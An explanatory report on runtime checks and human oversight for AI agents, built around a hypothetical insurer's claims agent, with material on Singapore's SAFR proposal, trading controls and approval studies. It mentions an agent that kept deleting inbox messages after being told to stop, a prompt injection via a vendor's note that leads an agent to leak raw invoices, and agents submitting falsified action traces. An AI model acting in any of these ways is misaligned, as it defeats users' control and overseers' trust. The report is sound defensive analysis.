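Besanson estimates that checks on simple values take between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds, and that checks that look up documents take tens of milliseconds. A call to a strong language model can take tens of seconds. The simulation in *SARC* assumes that a full set of checks adds 21 milliseconds to each step. Nobody measured that figure on a working system, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the checks would take less than three minutes a day in total for the claims agent's 800 claims.

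Using a second language model as the check would be much slower. Besanson also advises against it because the second model would be as unpredictable as the one it is supposed to restrain. This advice seems too strict, since fixed rules cannot judge whether a photograph looks doctored. The insurer could let a second model refuse or refer payments that have passed the fixed limits, but never let it approve a payment that has failed them.

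Human review delays an action far more than a software check does. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision, and the system refuses it if none arrives. Refusing by default keeps orders from being approved without review when the queue is long, and it suits purchase orders because the buyer can resubmit them the next morning. An automatic refusal would itself harm a family waiting for emergency housing, so an unanswered claim should stay open and pass to another handler.

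### Singapore's proposal

On 3 July 2026 Singapore's financial supervisor, MAS, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the software is operating. MAS developed the paper with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The paper covers agents that act without waiting for a person. According to Fintech News Singapore, these agents could settle insurance claims, among other tasks.

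SAFR is an industry proposal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. An insurer can ignore SAFR without breaking any rule, but the MAS guidelines on AI risk still apply to its agents.

The proposal addresses a gap between two existing controls. Banks test models before they use them, and auditors examine the results afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment of action. This summary comes from *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), which quotes the white paper at length. The article promotes software that Treblle sells for recording traffic between programs, so its claims about what banks need to buy deserve some caution.

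SAFR puts a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. For each action, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Boksic reports that the envelope includes the type, scope and details of the action, and a trace of "the tool calls made, data retrieved, and checks performed". For the burst pipe, it might contain the $1,400 payment, the clause that covers water damage, and a list of the photographs and invoices the agent read.

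Four components then deal with the envelope, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains:

- Agent identity matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other test.
- The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which come from its own policies, regulations, product terms and the instructions of users.
- The disposition engine tests the action against those rules and chooses an outcome.
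- The audit log keeps a record that the institution can add to but cannot alter unnoticed.

Some rules can be checked with a definite yes or no, such as whether a payment exceeds an exposure limit. Others concern the agent's reasoning, such as the quality of its evidence, and checking them often gives only a probability.

The disposition engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it, letting it proceed but flagging it for later attention. According to Boksic, five factors influence the choice: whether the institution can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Most resemble parts of the escalation rule p × d × L > c. Money, reversibility and harm to customers affect the loss L, and unusualness affects the chance of error p. None of the five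 reflects how many errors reviewers catch or how many cases they can handle, so an insurer that relied on them alone could still overwhelm its handlers.

The white paper also criticises how institutions escalate cases now. It describes a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Under SAFR, the audit log must contain the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority the engine checked it against, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. An insurer could use those times to check whether handlers were spending 12 minutes or 12 seconds on a claim.

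The obvious weakness is that the agent fills in the envelope, so a sophisticated attack could make it submit a false but consistent trace. Boksic says the white paper acknowledges this danger. Boksic recommends comparing the trace with an independent record of the agent's traffic. Treblle sells this kind of record, but the advice is sound. If the envelope lists a plumber's invoice for $1,400, the check should fetch the invoice from the claims file instead of relying on the description. This would confirm that the invoice exists and is for that amount, but not that a plumber wrote it.

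According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can install SAFR either by building the agent to produce an envelope before each action or by using a gateway that intercepts the calls an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway would probably suit an insurer that rents its agent from a vendor, since the agent doesn't have to submit anything. But a gateway receives mainly the payment instruction, and would capture less about the agent's reasons for it.

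The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) attributes the reports of these uses to MAS. In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write assessments, and in client engagement they prepare insights and draft material for staff. The last two uses are less risky than payments because a bad draft does no harm until someone relies on it. MAS's account mentions faster and more consistent work, but does not include how many actions the checks refused or how many losses they prevented.

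It is probably too early for such figures. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, a compliance software company, says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that many banks still run AI pilots in controlled environments. He adds that institutions will have to show that controls like SAFR are in place and work.

The first phase of SAFR mostly concerned agents that institutions run themselves. Customers also use agents, and a bank that receives an instruction from one cannot easily tell whom the agent represents or what it is allowed to do. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol to provide that information, as reported in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS will also set up a sandbox for controlled trials of agents that manage company cash and make payments with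 digital money. Chia advised consumers not to give agents their login details for now.

### A simulated test

SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints) resembles SAFR but continues to check after an action begins. A monitor can interrupt an action in progress, for example when its cost grows too large. An auditor then compares conditions before and after the action, and can block the next one if something has gone wrong. When one agent calls another, SARC permits only what every agent in the chain has authority to do. The insurer's customer-service agent may not send money, so it could not get around that restriction by asking the claims agent to pay.

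Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing agent rewarded for spending as much as possible. In each of 50 runs, the agent handled 1,000 orders under three rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and the agent had to slow down once its spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. These are the average results per run.

| Method | Large orders placed without approval | Times over the spending threshold | New suppliers not reviewed | Cases sent to people |
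|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Simple rule before large orders | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General rule engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

One simple rule, applied before orders were placed, stopped all the large ones, whereas the auditors learned of them only afterward. SARC's advantage on spending is less impressive than it looks because only the SARC version included a response that slowed the agent down. Besanson acknowledges that the general rule engine would probably have done as well with the same response. SARC also sent 160 cases to people in each run of 1,000 orders, which is 16 hours of work at six minutes per case.

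These results assume that the check never fails. In a further test, the check missed 10 per cent of the forbidden orders and didn't operate 5 per cent of the time, and an average of 3.66 large orders per run went through. The figures suggest that the remaining violations depend both on errors in the check and on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule, although Besanson concludes that they depend only on the errors. A check with those faults lets through 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5 per cent of forbidden orders, and 14.5 per cent of 26.8 is about 3.9, close to the simulated result. An agent that attempted twice as many forbidden orders would get about twice as many through. The simulation included no attacker trying to deceive the agent, and Besanson does not present it as evidence of how SARC would perform in a real company.

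### What stockbrokers already do

Stock markets have far more experience with automatic checks than users of AI agents do. Until 2011, some American brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's controls. Fast traders valued the microseconds this saved, but a faulty program could run up debts that the broker would have to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010.

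The rule requires brokers with access to a market to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject orders that have unreasonable prices or sizes or look like duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer cannot supply its own. Similarly, an agent shouldn't enforce its own limits. Each year, the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify them.

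European rules that have applied since January 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a stop function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Another control disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The stop function cannot reverse completed trades, so the limits determine how much damage a faulty program can do before someone stops it.

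#### Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital lost heavily in about 45 minutes because its new code had reached only seven of its eight servers. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had written the code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg filled a large order by sending out many small ones. It was supposed to stop when the large order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not tested Power Peg again.

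Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code. When customers' orders reached that server, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the large ones were complete.

Between about eight o'clock and the market open, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After trading began, engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

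Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Its first estimate of the loss was $440 million.

A fairly crude check would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total position, but no program applied that limit to new orders. Knight also lacked an automatic check, required by Rule 15c3-5, to stop orders when the whole firm's exposure passed a capital threshold. The loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the same rate, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have kept the loss to about $7 million, and enforcing the account's $2 million limit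 would have kept it to about $140,000. Neither check would have needed any information about Power Peg. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

#### Citigroup's London order

Citigroup's London business had automatic checks on 2 May 2022, but it relied mostly on warnings to protect against a large mistake. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings in May 2024.

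Citigroup's system blocked $248 billion of the order outright. For the rest, it showed the trader a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The system let the trader dismiss them all at once. The remaining $196 billion went to an algorithm that sells large orders in small portions over the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

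The sales were 24 times what the trader intended, but less than 1 per cent of what had passed the checks. The algorithm's slow pace limited the damage, much as the claims agent's hourly cap would. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised Citigroup for having no block that would have rejected the whole basket. The two regulators together fined the company about £61.6 million.

### Hard and soft limits

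A hard limit blocks an action outright, while a soft limit produces a warning that the person requesting the action can dismiss. Soft limits suit orders that are unusual but often legitimate, since blocking them all would stop too much honest business. Hard limits suit amounts that no genuine order would reach, and they can be useful even when set high. A hard limit of $10 billion on any basket would have stopped Citigroup's order and would probably never have delayed a genuine one.

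Even a hard limit needs an exception procedure. European rules let a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The insurer's procedure for raising its hourly cap after a hailstorm should work the same way, so that the person pressing for the payment can't also lift the limit.

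A warning can make a trader stop and think, but a software agent may respond to one by sending the same payment again. A soft limit on an agent therefore has to slow the agent down or bring in a person. In SARC, an agent may exceed a "soft" constraint at a declared cost, and the usual response is to slow it down. SAFR's "observe" outcome is weaker because the action goes ahead before anyone has read the flag, and staff may then fail to act on it, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

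### Whether the checks reduce accidents

Pre-trade controls are now routine, but there is little published evidence on whether they have made large accidents rarer. Knight's accident happened after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, and Citigroup's happened under the European requirements, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU. In August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to the market within minutes, and the SEC later found that staff had not followed the firm's policies on controls that could have prevented many of those orders. All three firms had missing, weak or neglected checks, so these cases are better evidence about compliance with the rules than about whether a well-built check works.

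Because such accidents are rare, statistics are also weak evidence of whether a rule works. Suppose a market had one large accident every five years on average before it introduced a rule, and accidents occur at random. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be a 14 per cent chance of no accidents in the following ten years. That chance would fall to 5 per cent over 15 years, but by then the market would have changed in many other ways.

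The number of blocked orders would be more informative, because it grows much faster than the number of disasters. A broker could sample blocked orders and find out how many were real mistakes. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of unintended sales from going to the algorithm, although nobody knows how much the algorithm would have sold before the trader noticed. The insurer could do the same with its claims agent from the first week, and also count how many honest customers the check delayed.

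### Harm that passes the check

A check cannot stop a harmful action that is within every limit. Suppose thieves learn that the claims agent pays up to $2,000 per claim, and they submit one convincing false claim for that amount every hour. The average hourly total rises from $30,000 to $32,000, well under the cap of $50,000 and within the normal variation of about $5,000. Over eight hours a day and 250 days, the thieves take $4 million, which is 16 times the insurer's tolerance for a single event. Lowering the cap enough to stop them would also stop hundreds of honest payments. Only examining many claims together is likely to reveal the theft.

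The check can also apply its rules correctly to false information. The theft described earlier begins with a change to a policyholder's bank details. The claims agent then pays the account on file, as the check requires. SARC's rule about chains of agents would not help, since each agent acts within its own authority and neither calls the other. The insurer would need a separate check on changes to bank details, such as a delay before the next payment or a call to the customer's old telephone number.

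Harm can also build up over several steps that are each permissible. An agent might read a customer's medical report, write a summary into the claim's notes and later copy those notes into a letter to a repair firm. A check that examines one action at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Besanson discusses a method by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy that checks each proposed action against the steps before it, so it could block the letter because the agent had read a medical report. Someone still has to anticipate the dangerous sequence and write a rule for it. If an agent asks customers from one neighbourhood for extra documents slightly more often than it asks other customers, no single request breaks a rule, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of requests.

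## Human approval, override and shutdown

The insurer relies on people to deal with harms that an automatic check cannot catch. A person overrides a system when they replace, reverse or stop its decision, and they can do this at three points. A handler can refuse a payment before the agent makes it. A supervisor can halt the agent while it works through the morning's claims. After a payment has been made, the insurer can try to recover the money and switch the agent off.

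Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, explain the usual terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" takes part in the decisions, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "in command" keeps final authority over the system. They recommend putting people in the loop when the risk is medium or high and on the loop when it is low. This advice assumes that reviewers will catch bad decisions, which they often fail to do.

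### What the person needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a framework by 20 researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a grasp of the situation, and they must still be able to do something that would help. If any of these conditions is missing, the rest are useless. For example, a claims handler may recognise a doctored photograph but lack permission to refuse the claim, or have permission but be reluctant to use it because a manager complains about slow work.

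For the claims agent, the needs differ by moment.

| | Approval before | Intervention during | Reversal or shutdown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 12 minutes a claim | Minutes, before losses pass the tolerance | Minutes to stop further payments, days to recover old ones |
| Information | The claim, its documents and the agent's earlier steps | Running totals and patterns across claims | A record of every payment the fault affected |
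| Competence | Can recognise an inflated bill | Can tell a fault from a busy day | Can stop the agent without making things worse |
| Authority | May refuse the payment | May pause the agent without asking a director | May switch it off and contact customers |
| No penalty | No quota of approvals | No blame for a false alarm | No blame for reporting the mistake |

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's duties showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other.

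In air traffic control, the safety of a shutdown depends largely on what happens after the system stops. Suppose software spaces the aircraft approaching an airport while a controller watches. If the software is switched off, the aircraft keep flying and the controller has to take over a dozen flights at once. The controller can do this safely only if they already know where each aircraft is and where it is heading. Shutdown is easier for an insurer because most claims can wait a day. The four trials tested whether the template was usable, not whether oversight designed with it prevents harm.

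### The difference in speed

The claims agent settles a claim every 36 seconds, but a handler takes 12 minutes to review one, so only selected claims can wait for approval.

During the failure described earlier, the agent pays a false claim every 3.6 seconds, too fast for anyone to refuse them one by one. Without the hourly cap, the insurer loses about $33,000 a minute and passes its $250,000 tolerance in seven and a half minutes, about as long as it takes to find the right person and explain the problem. With the cap, the insurer loses at most $50,000 whether a supervisor stops the agent after ten minutes or fifty. A limit therefore reduces the loss and makes human intervention practical, because it gives people time to work out what is happening.

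Software developers face the same difficulty with coding agents, which write and run programs on request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the stretch of work between a user's request and the agent's next stop) lasts about 45 seconds, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That leaves developers little time to intervene, and one who stops to answer a message may miss the whole turn. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Turns that long are hard to supervise because, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are poor at watching passively for long periods.

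### Stopping the agent

A person who wants to stop an agent needs a control that works without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop, because her instruction was just more text for it to process. The insurer's stop control should instead act on the pre-execution check, which holds the bank credentials. Once the check refuses every request, the agent can't use those credentials, whatever it does next.

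The insurer should also rehearse stopping the system, because people under pressure can make a fault worse. Knight Capital's engineers did so when they removed the working code from seven servers.

A supervisor also has to be willing to use the control. If the agent is off for a day, three handlers can review only 120 of the 800 claims that arrive, leaving 680 waiting. A supervisor will hesitate to cause that backlog on a suspicion. But suppose stopping the agent for an hour costs $500 in overtime and complaints, and leaving a real fault running for that hour costs $50,000. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 per cent. A supervisor who follows this rule may be wrong most of the time, so if the insurer reprimands people for false alarms, they will stop using the control.

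Partial stops make the decision easier. The supervisor could suspend payments while the agent keeps reading claims and preparing them for handlers, or suspend only travel claims if the problem seems to be there.

Reversing decisions is the last step, and the insurer may never recover some of the money. With a careful record, the insurer can at least identify which customers a fault affected and correct all the decisions, not only those that people complain about.

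### When overrides help and when they hurt

Most of the best evidence on overrides predates agents. It concerns software that made a recommendation, which a person could follow or reject.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers could still hire someone the test had rated below another applicant. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because of something useful they learned at interview, their hires should have stayed at least as long as those of other managers. The result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes, although the comparison is observational and length of stay is only one measure of a good employee.

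Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found something similar among American judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). An algorithm recommended whether to release defendants before trial, and judges could overrule it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges to estimate how well their decisions turned out. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

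Overrides worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

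*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

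Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the split.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who could recognise birds also knew when the software was wrong about one, whereas people guessing at hotel reviews had little basis for overruling it. This fits the field studies. The hotline staff and the best judges had relevant facts that the software did not use, but the hiring managers apparently put too much weight on their impressions.

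An accurate system is also hard to improve through overrides, because most of its decisions are already correct. Suppose the agent is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims and a handler overrides 40 at random. The handler would correct about one error and reverse 39 correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, at least half the overrides must correct an error to break even, so the handler must choose claims that are 25 times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. If the insurer sends handlers only doubtful claims, of which 10 per cent are wrong, the claims they override need to be only five times as likely to be wrong as the average doubtful claim.

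The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It can lead a handler to approve a bad payment because the agent recommended it, or to miss one because the agent didn't flag it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, the usual remedy, nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

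Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) qualify that result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants in any condition feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the interval for that estimate included zero. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

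The order of work may matter too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. In that research too, clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

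Handlers seldom learn whether a claim they refused was honest, and they may never find out that one they approved was false. The insurer can provide this feedback at little cost by sending handlers the outcomes of some of their decisions each month, which would at least let them learn which of their suspicions are worth trusting.

### How people approve agents' requests

Unlike the judges and hiring managers, a person supervising an agent that asks permission may get dozens of requests an hour, nearly all harmless, while trying to finish something else.

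Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because 97 per cent of the prompts may be safe to approve. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

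Two smaller experiments found higher rates. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

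The other experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tested harm that builds up over several permitted steps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so the request looks harmless. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence linking it to the earlier steps approved 24.2 per cent.

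| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The experiments differ in many ways, but the rarity of bad requests is probably one reason for the gap. A reviewer who finds something wrong with every second request keeps looking. The testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, in a project that wasn't theirs. Like the testers, the insurer's handlers will rarely see an error. The agent makes only about four a day, so at most about 3 per cent of the 120 claims they review will be wrong. If they caught 13.6 per cent of errors instead of the 80 per cent assumed earlier, a $12 review of a $2,000 claim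 would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 4.4 per cent.

Better evidence helps, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues it also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Volunteers who got the same facts as a plain list in time order approved 32.5 per cent of unsafe requests, and the difference between that and the linked version could be due to chance. With either version, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a link across several steps. The study had 20 people per version and no preregistered analysis, so it is suggestive at best.

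#### Fewer questions

Yan tested whether asking people for approval less often is a good way to save their attention. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group's rate of blocking unwanted activity was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action.

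The main reason was that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study cannot establish that. People in all the groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether they are. Some of the "unwanted" actions were harmless, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited part of the rules group later instead of assigning it at random.

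In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model decides whether each of the agent's actions can proceed. This model is a classifier, trained to sort requests into allowed and blocked. When it blocks an action, the user hears about it only if the agent can't find another way or the classifier keeps blocking the agent. The classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. By that count, requiring human approval as well would have added almost nothing, raising the total only to 943.

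These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells, measured on commands it chose. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the automatic check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still misses 11 per cent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. This division of labour is reasonable if such changes are rare enough for people to read them properly. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another.

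#### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they become less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's February figures, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval. They interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent), neither of which is mainly about preventing harm.

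Independent data give a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. They objected about ten times as often after it had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in 45.7 per cent of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, so users had to find most of the problems themselves.

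Correcting an agent's work afterwards suits programming, where a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. But developers still accept code with security weaknesses. Commits (saved sets of changes) introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. A payment is harder to undo than a change to a draft program, so an insurer shouldn't assume that little advance approval is safe because programmers manage with it.

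Developers say they want a more selective approach. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 65 per cent wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent varies not only with the risk of the task but also with how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. An organisation that leaves supervision to individual judgement will therefore get the least of it when people are tired and from those who trust the agent most.

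### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Kandikatla and Radeljić quote it, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
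- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but they don't set a minimum time for each decision or the share of errors an overseer should catch, and they don't protect someone who stops a system by mistake.

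These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The listed uses include setting prices and assessing risk for life and health insurance but not settling claims for burst pipes, so the claims agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

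### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and can rarely tell the two apart. If so, requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. For example, an agency that could not justify letting software cut a family's benefits can adopt the same software once an official signs each decision.

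The official also becomes someone to blame, a position researchers call a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the insurer gives a handler 40 claims a day and praises quick work. The handler approves a false claim that the agent had rated as sound, and investigators record human error. The vendor that sold the agent and the managers who set the workload avoid blame. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

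Much of the evidence supports Green's description. The testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands even though they formally controlled every one. The hotline staff are a counterexample, since they resisted wrong scores without special training, but they had better information than most reviewers get.

### Testing the reviewers

Supporters of human oversight can reply that an organisation should measure whether its reviewers catch errors, rather than assume they do. Gaube and colleagues take this approach in their definition, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures and recording how many the screeners find.

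The insurer could add one invented false claim to the handlers' work each working day to measure how many they catch. The 250 claims a year would cost $3,000 in reviewing time. If handlers catch about 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide how many claims are worth reviewing. Handlers would also see bad claims more often, which may help them stay alert. The insurer would have to cancel any payment a handler approved by mistake on an invented claim, and use the results to improve training, evidence and workloads before judging individuals. With three handlers, each would see only about 83 invented claims a year, so one who caught 75 per cent might be no worse than one who caught 85 per cent.

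Test claims measure only how well handlers catch the kinds of error that testers thought to include. Handlers may spot doctored photographs but miss a new kind of fraud. If the test claims look slightly artificial, handlers will learn to recognise them, and the catch rate will overstate how well they detect errors in real claims.

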